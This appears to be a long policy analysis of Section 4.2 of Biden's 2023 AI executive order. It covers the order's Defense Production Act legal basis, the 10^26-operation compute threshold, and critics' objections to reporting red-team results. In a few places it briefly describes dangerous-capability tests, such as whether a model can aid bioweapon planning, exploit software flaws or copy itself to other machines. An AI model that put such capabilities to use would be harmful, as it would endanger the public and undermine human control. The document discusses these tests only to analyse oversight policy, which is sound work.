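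Mehra turned to *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, for the link required between a president's order and a statute. Bill Clinton had issued an order under the Procurement Act, a law on government purchasing that gives the president similarly broad discretion. According to Mehra, the court acknowledged the law's breadth but still looked for a clear "nexus", or connection, between the order and the law's purposes. Mehra would likewise require a president who wanted disclosures from AI companies to show how the disclosures bear on the supply of goods and services critical to defense, identify specific threats, and choose measures that meet tangible defense needs.

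*Reich* gives this test less support than Mehra suggests. Clinton's order allowed the government to refuse large contracts to companies that permanently replaced striking workers, and the court struck it down because it conflicted with federal labor law, not because of the nexus. But Mehra's broader point is widely accepted. In *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court refused to let Harry Truman seize steel mills during the Korean War, and since then presidents have not been able to assume that judges will accept their own account of their powers.

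### BIS's four reasons

The government published its legal reasoning in September 2024, four months before Mehra's brief. BIS wrote the proposed rule as an amendment to its existing survey regulations and cited both the general power in Section 705 and the sentence on industry studies.

BIS began its argument in the Federal Register by noting that defense suppliers already used AI. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers used it to improve accuracy and maneuverability, makers of satellites and radar used it to separate signals from noise, and cybersecurity firms used it to respond to attacks faster. BIS expected dual-use foundation models to improve these products further, so American suppliers would have to adopt them to keep up with foreign competitors. Congress had found in the DPA that the competitiveness of American industry affects its ability to support the national defense.

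From there BIS gave four reasons for collecting the information:

- Defense suppliers would need access to capable models. Officials had to know how many companies were building them, or had the hardware to do so, in order to decide whether to stimulate development.
- An unreliable model inside a weapon or a vehicle could injure or kill people. Officials wanted to know how developers trained and tested their models before defense suppliers relied on them.
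- Hostile actors might disable or manipulate a model. Officials needed details of each company's cybersecurity to judge which models were safe enough for defense work.
- Foreign adversaries or terrorists might use models to develop weapons. Officials wanted red-team results so that they could decide whether defense suppliers needed investment to counter these dangers, and whether safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate.

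BIS could justify a survey of any industry with the kind of reason it gave about access to models. A government that may one day subsidize an industry, or require it to fill government orders first, has an interest in knowing how much the industry can produce. The reasons about reliability and cybersecurity also fit the act fairly well, since a defense supplier cannot use a product that fails or that an enemy can sabotage.

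BIS's reason about adversaries is the weakest. BIS connected it to investment in defense suppliers, but checking that a private company has adequate safeguards against misuse is closer to regulation than to a study of industrial capacity. This reason covered most of the red-team results that worried critics.

BIS could have made a stronger case. It quoted only the first sentence of the act's definition of national defense and left out the one on emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure. A model that can find and exploit software flaws threatens power grids and communications networks more directly than it threatens the supply of tanks. The act also defines homeland security to include efforts to reduce the country's vulnerability to terrorism, which would seem to cover finding out whether a model could help terrorists make biological weapons.

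### Does Section 705 require an emergency?

Section 705 does not mention an emergency or require the president to declare one before asking for information. Congress did include such a condition in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which allows a president to act only after declaring a national emergency. Biden based the separate duties for cloud providers on IEEPA.

Other parts of the DPA refer to peacetime. In the declaration of policy in the U.S. Code's *Defense Production Act of 1950*, Congress wrote that agencies responsible for defense purchasing should "continuously assess the capability of the domestic industrial base" under "both peacetime and emergency conditions". Mehra quotes a passage of the act about meeting defense requirements "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". BIS has carried out its surveys for decades, including in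 peacetime. Chilson's objection that there was no emergency therefore fails on the text, at least for Section 705.

In July 2024 the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* reached a similar view. It called two of the public arguments against Section 4.2 "legally dubious", namely that the DPA is about production and that AI was not a national emergency. The institute, a legal research group, was looking for existing powers the government could use to oversee advanced AI, so it may have been inclined to read the DPA generously.

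The institute's reservations deserve more weight for the same reason. It found the use of Section 705 in Biden's order "aggressive" for peacetime and saw "potentially troubling issues relating to executive overreach". It noted that President George H. W. Bush objected in 1992 to peacetime surveys of the industrial base because they would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. Bush's objection has no legal force, and it implies that the section could support such surveys, since he would otherwise have had no reason to object. In 2003 Congress wrote industry studies into Section 705 and did not confine them to wartime.

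The institute was also struck that the reporting duties had no end date. Earlier surveys, such as the assessment of information and communications technology supply chains that BIS and its partners completed in February 2022, had recorded an industry's condition at one time. Biden wanted AI companies to report on an "ongoing basis", and BIS's proposed rule would have required reports every quarter.

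Congress's instruction to "continuously assess" industry helps the government only somewhat on this point, because it is a statement of policy that grants no new power and mainly concerns production, including suppliers, materials and skilled workers. Section 705 sets no limit on how often the government may ask for information. It does require officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they begin, which is easier for a single survey than for a standing program. The proposed rule's catch-all heading for anything that raised national security concerns would have made this harder still. A court might well have accepted repeated reporting but narrowed the catch-all.

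### Do industry surveys count as production?

Surveys under Section 705 help officials decide whether they need to use the act's other powers, and the section does not require a survey to produce anything. Chilson acknowledged this in the same testimony, noting that the government mostly uses the section for assessments that show where it should pay to expand capacity. BIS's surveys of rare earth elements and the C-17 aircraft did not themselves produce metal or aircraft. If a demand for information were lawful only when it increased output, most of these surveys would have been unlawful.

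The reporting duties are better judged by whether each item of information could help officials assess the industry's ability to support the national defense. The location and computing power of a large cluster plainly could, because a cluster is productive capacity. A company's plans to train new models could too. Information about who holds a model's weights, and how securely, is also reasonably connected to that ability, because a rival state that steals the weights gains the same capability without having to develop the model itself.

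Some red-team results are closer than others to what a survey usually covers. Any defense buyer would want to know whether a model follows instructions reliably. A test of whether it can copy itself to other machines is further from the usual subject, and the order's item on using software "to influence real or virtual events" is so vague that it is hard to connect to anything in particular.

The attorneys general's distinction between production and regulation would have been a valid objection to an order that licensed a product or set safety standards, because Section 705 does not let the president do either. But Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a model, so it did not create the "gatekeeping function" described in their letter.

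Companies would have to report how their models performed on tests that followed federal guidance, and any steps they had taken to improve the results. Chilson argued that this would press them to adopt the government's quality standards in consumer products. That pressure could have been real, although many disclosure laws create similar pressure. The legal problem would have become serious if officials had used Section 705 to make companies run tests they had not chosen to run, because the power to obtain reports does not obviously include the power to order tests.

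Chilson's argument about Congress depends on whether Section 705 covers the reporting duties. If it does, Congress itself authorized them, and bills it has not passed do not suspend that law. Congress could still amend the act's definitions to widen or narrow its scope, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* noted. The National Taxpayers Union urged Congress to narrow them.

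### The purposes that Mehra attributed to the order

Mehra's test depends on why the government wanted the information. The brief attributes three aims to the reporting duties: to help ensure that AI systems work as intended and "are ethically developed"; to let Americans know when they are looking at AI-generated content; and to limit irresponsible uses that could worsen fraud, bias and disinformation, harm workers and stifle competition. Mehra concluded that the duties rested on vague concerns with no clear connection to national defense.

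All three aims come from the opening sections of the order, where Biden explained his AI policy as a whole. In Section 4.2, he gave a separate purpose for the reports, telling the Commerce Department to require them in order to secure and check the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and for protecting critical infrastructure. Companies had to hand over existing red-team results on four subjects, which did not include bias, employment or the labeling of AI-generated content. Biden addressed those elsewhere in the order and under other powers.

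The passage about availability seriously weakens Mehra's argument because it uses the language of supply that Mehra thought was missing. It also counts against Chilson's argument, which quoted part of it but stopped before the words about national defense. The opening sections still matter, because Biden told agencies to follow their principles when carrying out the order, and a court could have used them to interpret Section 4.2. The word "including" also shows that he wanted safe and reliable AI for more than defense. A skeptical judge could have concluded that defense was a convenient reason for a broader policy, much as the attorneys general had alleged.

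Mehra's brief did not address the four reasons in BIS's proposed rule. These were the government's best attempt to connect the reporting duties to the DPA, and they linked most of the requested information to a decision that officials might make under it. However, BIS had sent out its mandatory survey in January 2024 and did not give the full explanation until September.

Later events have undercut the claim that AI had little to do with defense. The National Taxpayers Union's main evidence no longer holds, because AI models reached gold-medal standard on Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025. By February 2026, the Pentagon considered one company's model important enough to threaten to obtain it under the DPA.

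### What Mehra conceded

Mehra thought a president could sometimes demand information from AI companies. If Trump ordered them to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, Mehra expected courts to defer to Trump, who could rely on his constitutional power over foreign affairs or his "broad statutory authority" under the DPA. Mehra also suggested that a president could use the act to make developers evaluate their models and train them to counter hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on defense networks.

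These concessions greatly weaken the objection that the DPA is only about production. If such orders would be lawful, the DPA can compel AI companies with no defense contracts to provide information as well as goods, even without a shortage. Mehra's proposal on training would have gone further than Section 4.2, which required companies to report on their models but not to change them.

The remaining disagreement is about how a president must justify the demand and how narrow it must be. Section 4.2 covered much of what Mehra would allow, including the security of training runs and model weights and the results of tests for hacking ability. An order limited to these subjects and supported by findings about particular foreign threats would probably have met most of Mehra's conditions, though it might not have if it also covered influence on "real or virtual events".

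Mehra warned, however, that it would not be enough for a president to claim that the reports might in theory help the United States against its adversaries. Mehra also thought that compute thresholds and heavy paperwork would slow American developers down and so harm the national defense. That objection is partly about the burden of reporting, and Section 705 leaves the president a good deal of discretion to decide which burdens are justified.

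### The major questions doctrine

Critics could have invoked the major questions doctrine even if the ordinary meaning of Section 705 favored the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the doctrine requires "clear congressional authorization" for executive actions of extraordinary economic or political significance. Judges are particularly wary when an agency discovers "an unheralded power" in an old statute. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to Biden's plan to cancel student loans, which relied on a law allowing officials to "waive or modify" the rules for those loans.

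Mehra thought Section 4.2 might be significant enough to qualify, but had no figures for its cost. The brief instead cited the staff that companies would need and possible delays in releasing products. It also cited the 694 AI-related bills that state legislators introduced in 2024 as a sign of political importance. This evidence is weak. Those bills dealt with AI in general, while Section 4.2 required reports from the few companies that trained the largest models or held the largest clusters. That is a much smaller undertaking than canceling student debt nationwide.

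The argument about novelty is better. BIS had long used its power to survey companies, but no earlier administration had used that power to collect the results of safety tests of a consumer technology at regular intervals. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a legal paper that repeats parts of Mehra's critique, nonetheless describes the DPA as "not a completely untenable source of authority" for regulating AI. It adds that Congress need not specify a policy in advance, so long as the statute makes clear that the policy falls within the agency's authority. Section 705 explicitly mentions reports, which makes a reporting duty much easier to defend than a licensing scheme would be.

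In January 2025 it was also uncertain whether the major questions doctrine applied to presidents as well as agencies. The Supreme Court came close to deciding this in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the February 2026 case on Trump's emergency tariffs. Six justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorize the tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on the doctrine, but only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined him on that point, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary methods of interpretation were enough.

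The ruling has mixed implications for Section 4.2. Roberts wrote that "There is no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" and that the doctrine can apply even in foreign affairs (quoted in Reason, 2026). If a majority adopts that view, it would weaken Mehra's suggestion that a president could avoid the doctrine by directing an order at foreign threats.

However, the part of the opinion that six justices joined would tend to support a reporting duty. They noted that IEEPA lists several specific things a president may do to imports, none of which involves raising revenue. Section 705 has a comparable list of ways to gather information, which includes reports but not a license to train a model.

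### What Loper Bright changed

Before June 2024, the government would also have had the advantage in court of *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains.

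BIS published its proposed rule ten weeks after the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so it could no longer expect judges to defer to its view that "national defense" extends to the results of red-teaming. It could still try to persuade them, since the majority wrote that an agency's interpretation may be especially useful if it dates from the time of the statute and has stayed consistent since. That would support BIS's general practice of surveying industries more than its inclusion of dangerous-capability tests, which was new.

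*Loper Bright* left intact the discretion that Congress deliberately gives the executive branch. The majority singled out "appropriate" as a word that "leaves agencies with flexibility", and Section 705 contains both that word and "in his discretion". In such cases a court sets the outer limits of the power and then checks that the agency has reasoned sensibly within them. *Chevron* deference was never about this kind of discretion, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024), so the government lost little of it when the Court overruled *Chevron*.

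In a case about Section 4.2, judges would have decided for themselves whether studying advanced AI models helps to administer the DPA. If they thought it did, they would have had good reason to let the president largely decide which questions to ask.

### Why no court ruled

When the Institute for Law & AI published its assessment in July 2024, nobody had sued over the legality of Section 4.2. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation had sued, but only to obtain government records. Trump later revoked the order, so there was no longer a reporting requirement to challenge.

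A company that received the January survey could have answered under protest and asked a court to block further demands. It could also have refused, risking a criminal conviction, and raised the legal question when the government tried to enforce the duty. Neither course was very attractive. Many leading developers had already promised to share safety information voluntarily, and BIS kept their answers confidential. It would have been more natural for a trade group to challenge the final rule, but BIS never issued it.

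Biden's reading of the DPA therefore became a precedent that no judge had examined. In February 2026, the Pentagon made its threat against the AI company Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the earlier reporting duties made it harder for the company to claim that the DPA does not reach AI at all. Those duties did not make every demand under the act lawful, and Rozenshtein considered an order to hand over a product far more coercive than a request for reports.

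## Was 10^26 operations a sensible trigger for reporting?

Critics of Section 4.2 objected both to Biden's legal authority and to how he chose which companies had to report. A developer had to report if its training run exceeded 10^26 operations, but Biden did not explain why he chose that figure. Hooker (2024), who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, found in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no policy relying on a compute threshold had justified its figure. Later critics often relied on the essay.

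### What 10^26 operations amounts to

Developers can estimate how much compute a language model's training will take before they start. They multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

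Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models, gives the same figure, which is 38% of the threshold. To reach 10^26 operations, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens, or train a model with more than a trillion parameters on the same data.

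Heim and Koessler (2024) illustrate in *Training Compute Thresholds* how much hardware it takes to perform 10^26 operations. A single Nvidia A100, a chip commonly used for training in the early 2020s, can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, it would need roughly 10,000 years to reach 10^26.

A cluster at the order's separate threshold of 10^20 operations per second would match the capacity of about 320,000 A100 chips. Running at its theoretical maximum, it would take 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations. At 40% utilisation, it would take about 29 days, which is more realistic because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

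The threshold was therefore far out of reach for most developers in 2023, but the largest were close to it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, a fifth of the threshold, and that Google used about half the threshold to train Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which it announced five weeks after Biden signed the order. In September 2024 BIS wrote in the Federal Register that it still believed the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The European Union chose a threshold ten times lower, 10^25, for the extra duties in its AI Act.

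### The case against compute as a proxy

Biden's advisers were worried about models that could help people build weapons, attack computer systems or evade human control. The number of operations in a training run is only indirect evidence that a model could do any of these things. More compute tends to make a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm, but both relationships are imprecise. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls a model's capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk, and training compute a "very imperfect" one.

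The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws, which are statistical relationships showing that a model's errors in predicting text fall fairly smoothly as developers use more compute. Hooker argued that this gives regulators little help, because researchers have a poor record of predicting which specific abilities will appear at a given scale. Officials could not know whether a model would become useful to a bioweapons developer at 10^25, 10^26 or 10^27 operations.

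Hooker also gave examples of small models that beat large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with eight billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM with only 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker credited better training data and methods. These comparisons are a little weaker as evidence against the threshold than they look, because they are based on parameters, while the order's threshold was set in operations. A small model trained on a great deal of text can use as much compute as a larger one trained on less. But Hooker is right that better data and methods let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* tracks how quickly such improvements reduce the amount needed.

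*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes three further ways to get a more capable model without a larger training run. A developer can let the finished model use more compute on each question, for instance by reasoning at length or by generating many answers and choosing the best. The developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation, or fine-tune an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the compute used in its original training.

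Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, cite estimates that changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. By those estimates, a developer could make a model trained with a fifth of the order's threshold as capable as one trained with between 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 operations.

Hooker also warned that the rules for counting operations were so loose that developers could manipulate the count. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on the essay, asked governments to define the calculation. BIS partly did so in its proposed rule by counting fine-tuning towards the total.

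Heim and Koessler would have left fine-tuning out of the total. They argued that scaling laws describe only the main training run, that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and that other companies repeat it many times on the same model. This was reasonable in 2024, but BIS's choice to count fine-tuning now looks better. Since late 2024 developers have used far more compute after the main run to train models to reason, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites an estimate that they could increase this tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of the main run's compute to 100% in eight months. Epoch AI also raises the harder question of whether a small model's total should include the compute that went into a large model that wrote its training data.

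### The reply: a first filter

Heim and Koessler accepted most of the technical objections. They agreed that some models trained with a lot of compute pose little danger, that some trained with little compute could pose a lot, and that better algorithms gradually weaken the relationship between compute and danger. They disagreed with Hooker about what a compute threshold is for. They thought it should only identify the models that deserve a closer look, and that officials should decide on any safeguards later, using better evidence.

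For that purpose compute has practical advantages:

- A developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model.
- It is cheap to calculate, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model or its data.
- It rises with cost, so a high threshold spares university labs and small companies.
- A developer that cuts its compute to avoid the threshold will, with the same methods, usually get a weaker model.

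The alternatives to compute tend to become available too late. Tests of dangerous capabilities are closer to what officials want to know, but a company can run them only on a model that already exists. The number of users is a good sign of how much harm a faulty model could do, but it is unknown until after release. Heim and Koessler suggested combining such measures with compute later in a model's life.

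Heim and Koessler thought that the order mostly used compute in this way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* takes the same view, and argues that governments should not use compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Section 4.2 did not do that, because it required reports but not permission. A false alarm from an imperfect proxy does much less damage if it leads to paperwork than if it leads to a ban.

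The order's threshold determined who had to provide information, so it should be judged by whether it reached the developers whose information mattered. Hooker instead judged compute thresholds by whether they reduce risk, and concluded that they would probably fail. Hooker is right by that test, because counting operations doesn't reduce risk by itself. Hooker also asked governments to say which future risks they have in mind, and Biden partly did so by naming three in the order.

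One of the bluntest attacks on compute thresholds made an exception for reporting. In spring 2024, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that any threshold leads to one of two bad results. If officials keep raising it to follow the largest models, it covers only the biggest companies, which already test their models, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If officials leave it at 10^26, much of the industry eventually comes under government oversight. Ball wanted to stop using compute as a trigger for regulating models, but he was willing to keep reporting requirements for frontier training runs to give policymakers "some peace of mind". Section 4.2 of the order was such a requirement, though it may have asked for more detail than he had in mind.

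### The Center for Data Innovation's alternative

In October 2024 Hodan Omaar put the objection directly to BIS in the Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally favours new technology. Its comment was friendlier to the reporting duties than most of the campaign. Omaar wrote that "knowledge is power" and that data on the AI industry would help the government understand what American companies could do and where they were vulnerable.

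Omaar objected mainly to the trigger. Citing Hooker, he warned that BIS could miss models that performed very well on little compute while it collected reports on larger models that posed hardly any threat. He asked BIS to base the duty on a model's performance and to adjust the standard as AI changed. This would also make the Commerce Department more consistent, because its AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST, had published draft guidelines in July 2024 that recommended judging the risk of misuse by a model's capabilities. Omaar admitted that the relationship between capability and harm can be unclear too, but thought capability was a much better place to start.

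The comparison with the institute's guidelines leaves out a difference in purpose. The institute was advising developers on how to assess models they already had, while BIS was trying to find out who would train a powerful model in the next six months. Developers cannot report the performance of a model they have not yet trained, so BIS would have lost its advance notice if a performance standard had replaced the compute threshold. BIS would also have needed a particular test and a passing score, and Omaar proposed neither. A performance standard could have worked well as a second trigger, for models that turned out to be unexpectedly capable.

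### Open-source models

Omaar's other concern was open-source AI, where developers publish a model's weights for anyone to use and modify. BIS wanted to know who owned and possessed the weights and how they protected them. Omaar argued that a project with many informal contributors in several countries may have no clear owner, and that volunteers are badly placed to track ownership and security. A central reporting requirement might discourage them from taking part and slow the sharing of improvements. Omaar asked BIS to adjust the reporting for open-source models while keeping the necessary security oversight, but left the details to the agency.

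The investors and technologists who signed the open letter of November 2023 had raised a broader fear for open-source software. In written testimony, Chilson connected the letter to the order's very broad definition of AI, saying it might make it hard for open-source projects to comply. That definition mattered for other parts of the order, but meeting it was not enough to trigger reporting under Section 4.2, which also required a potential dual-use foundation model and, in practice, a training run above 10^26 operations.

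No open-source model is known to have exceeded 10^26 training operations while the order was in force. The volunteers Omaar described were also unlikely to reach that threshold soon, because a training run that large is very expensive. A company such as Meta was more likely to have to report, and it trains its models itself and knows who did the work. BIS's proposed trigger would not normally have caught people who adapted a published model either, because it applied to whoever carried out a training run above the threshold, and their runs would have been far smaller.

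The questions about weights fit open models badly. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot list everyone who has a copy, and there is not much left to protect. A short clause exempting published models from those questions would have solved this, and the company would still have had to report its training plans and test results. BIS did exempt open models from its January 2025 export rule, partly because the best of them were still less powerful than the best closed ones, according to the lobbying firm ML Strategies.

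### How many models have crossed the threshold

The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have exceeded 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, about four weeks after Trump revoked the order. These are Epoch AI's estimates for some well-known models:

| Model | Estimated training operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
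| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (2023) | 5.0 × 10^25 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150% |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 500% |

Some of these numbers are little better than informed guesses. Epoch AI calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true one could be as low as 5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. Its figure for GPT-4.5 is also below the threshold, but it estimated that from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, implies that OpenAI used between 3 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 operations for the same model.

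Outsiders therefore cannot say exactly how many models exceed 10^26 operations in late 2026. In mid-2025 Epoch AI knew of 33 models that had probably used more than 10^25, but could not give a figure for eight of them. Its median forecast in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) was about ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. This uncertainty is an argument for reporting, since developers know how much compute they have used.

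The largest training runs have grown less than the long-term trend suggests. Epoch AI finds that compute for frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, but well into 2026 its summary of key findings still listed the July 2025 model Grok 4 as the largest known run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause to a shortage of chips and to cheaper ways of improving models after the main run. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the next run of 10^27 operations would probably not come before 2027.

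### How quickly the number aged

Critics were right that a fixed threshold would soon cover many more developers. Epoch AI's median forecast is that 235 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, and even its conservative forecast is 61. Hardware is part of the reason. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more computing power each year, and the largest known data center has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 10^26 operations in about two days. One of the threshold's main advantages was that it spared smaller companies, and it would no longer do so by the end of the decade.

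Biden had allowed for the threshold becoming outdated by telling the Commerce Secretary to update the technical conditions for reporting regularly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) invited comments on those conditions and expected that future changes might limit the number of companies that had to report. Its proposed rule kept the model threshold at 10^26 operations, which was defensible when hardly any model had reached it. Trump revoked the order before BIS had much reason to change the number, so nobody knows how well the threshold would have kept up with AI development.

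It is also hard to say whether the threshold should have risen or fallen. Better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But cheaper hardware means more small companies would have to report, and experience may show that models of a given size are safe, which are reasons to raise it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says that updating is perhaps the most important element of any AI policy, and that an outdated threshold can cover too many models and too few at the same time.

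Hooker proposed setting the threshold each year at a percentile of the models released, and using it alongside an index of several risk measures. A percentile threshold would keep the number of reports manageable, and developers could still know in advance whether they had to report if officials based it on the previous year's models. But the threshold would rise with the frontier, so it would not address older, dangerous capabilities that had become cheap to develop.

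### What smaller models can do

Some very capable models have used far less compute than the threshold. According to the LessWrong discussion, the main training of DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, both from Chinese companies, took about 3 × 10^24 operations each, or 3% of the threshold. Both models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only the active ones count in the calculation. For DeepSeek's model, 37 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens give about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

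GPT-5 is a more important case for an American reporting duty. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Epoch AI roughly estimated that new methods of training models to reason let developers cut the compute of the main run about tenfold without losing performance. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it applied the safeguards it reserves for models that might help a novice create biological weapons, as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could give such help. If Epoch AI's lower figure for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5 was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so its own training run would not have triggered the duty even though the model raised one of the order's central worries.

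OpenAI would probably still have had to report something. The proposed rule also covered companies with a large enough computing cluster, and BIS intended to ask those that developed dual-use foundation models about their models too. It is less clear whether BIS would have asked about models below the compute threshold, because it generally intended the reporting duties to apply to models that met its technical conditions. A rule explicitly requiring a company above either the compute or the cluster threshold to report on all its most capable models would have removed the doubt.

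A lower threshold would not have made DeepSeek or Moonshot AI report, because BIS could require reports only from Americans, American companies and people in the United States. The Chinese models show that compute is an unreliable guide to capability, but not that BIS should have chosen a different number.

Capabilities also spread quickly from the largest developers to others. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open model at cyberattack-related tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. The finding does not establish how much compute Z.ai used, but such a short gap supports Ball's argument that rules for the largest models alone cannot contain a danger for long. It also gives officials a reason to want early reports from frontier companies, since any capabilities those companies find in testing may be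 widely available half a year later.

### Did any company stay below the threshold?

Chilson predicted that developers might limit their models to avoid reporting, and argued in written testimony that Section 4.2 "discourages production" of models above a certain size. Ball compared the threshold to American banking law, which also imposes stricter rules on larger firms. Banks generally want to grow, which counters any temptation to stay small, but developers already want to reduce compute because it is a cost, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

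The same reasoning suggests that the extra incentive was small. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent around $500 million on training Grok 4. A company that could save a tenth of that through better methods would do so whether or not it also avoided reporting. If it could not find better methods, staying below the threshold would have meant releasing a weaker model than its competitors'.

No company is publicly known to have kept a training run below 10^26 operations to avoid reporting. Grok-3 is the clearest evidence against the prediction that companies would do this. A cluster at the order's reporting threshold for clusters, working at 40% utilisation, would have needed about 133 days to train it, and one twice as fast would have needed more than two months. xAI must therefore have planned the run, and probably carried out most of it, while the reporting duties were in force.

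OpenAI released GPT-5 almost seven months after the reporting duties had ended, so they probably don't explain its decision to keep the model small. Epoch AI attributes that decision to competitive pressure to release a better model quickly, and to OpenAI not yet having the data or computing time to apply its new methods to a larger one. The prediction that developers would stay below the threshold to avoid reporting never had a long test. The order lasted less than fifteen months, only the largest developers could have crossed the threshold in that time, and a company that did hold back would have had little reason to announce it.

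## What were the objections to disclosing red-team results and security measures?

A company whose training run passed the threshold had to report the size of the run, the results of its red-team tests and the details of how it protected its models. Critics objected most to the last two requirements. Some feared that hackers would steal this information or that officials would use it to influence what AI systems tell people. Others feared that later presidents would demand similar secrets from other industries.

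### What companies had to hand over

Until NIST issued testing guidance, companies had to report any red-team tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and influence on events. The order did not specify the kind of test, but developers already ran tests on several of these subjects. For biological weapons, testers may compare how far untrained people get in planning an attack with the model's help and without it. For software vulnerabilities, they give the model flawed programs and see whether it can find the flaws and write code that exploits them. A self-replication test checks whether a model can copy itself to another computer and keep running there.

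It is harder to tell what Biden meant by "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events". He may have meant a model that operates other programs, for instance to move money or control equipment. But the phrase also describes flooding social media with automated posts before an election.

Companies also had to describe what they had done about the problems they found, such as changing a model to improve its performance on the tests or strengthening its security. A company that discovered its model gave useful advice on growing a pathogen would have reported both the discovery and any filter it added in response. The order did not list model weights, source code or training data among the things companies had to submit.

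Biden meant the four subjects to apply only until NIST wrote its guidance. After that, companies were to report how their models performed in "relevant" tests based on the guidance, so it would have largely determined what they had to report. NIST's AI Safety Institute published draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful models in July 2024, when they were due. *Comment for the Record on the July 2024 NIST AI Safety Paper* (2024), from the trade group NetChoice, called the draft "unfortunately pessimistic" and pointed out that Biden had ordered the paper but had not dictated its tone.

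In its proposed rule that September, BIS still asked for the results of "relevant AI red-team testing" but dropped the condition that the tests be based on NIST's guidance. That would have left BIS to decide which tests were relevant.

### The risk of theft

John Villasenor, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, raised the security objection about three weeks after Biden signed the order, in Brookings' *How the White House's AI Executive Order could increase U.S. cyber vulnerabilities* (2023). He compared an AI developer to a jewelry store, which is safe partly because thieves have to guess how the owner protects it. He argued that if a developer told the government how it guarded its model weights, hackers who stole the report would have a "roadmap" for stealing the weights.

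Villasenor also argued that a government list of computing clusters' locations and capacity would give a foreign adversary a "target list" for a cyberattack on American computing infrastructure. He expected adversaries to try to steal the list well before they needed it.

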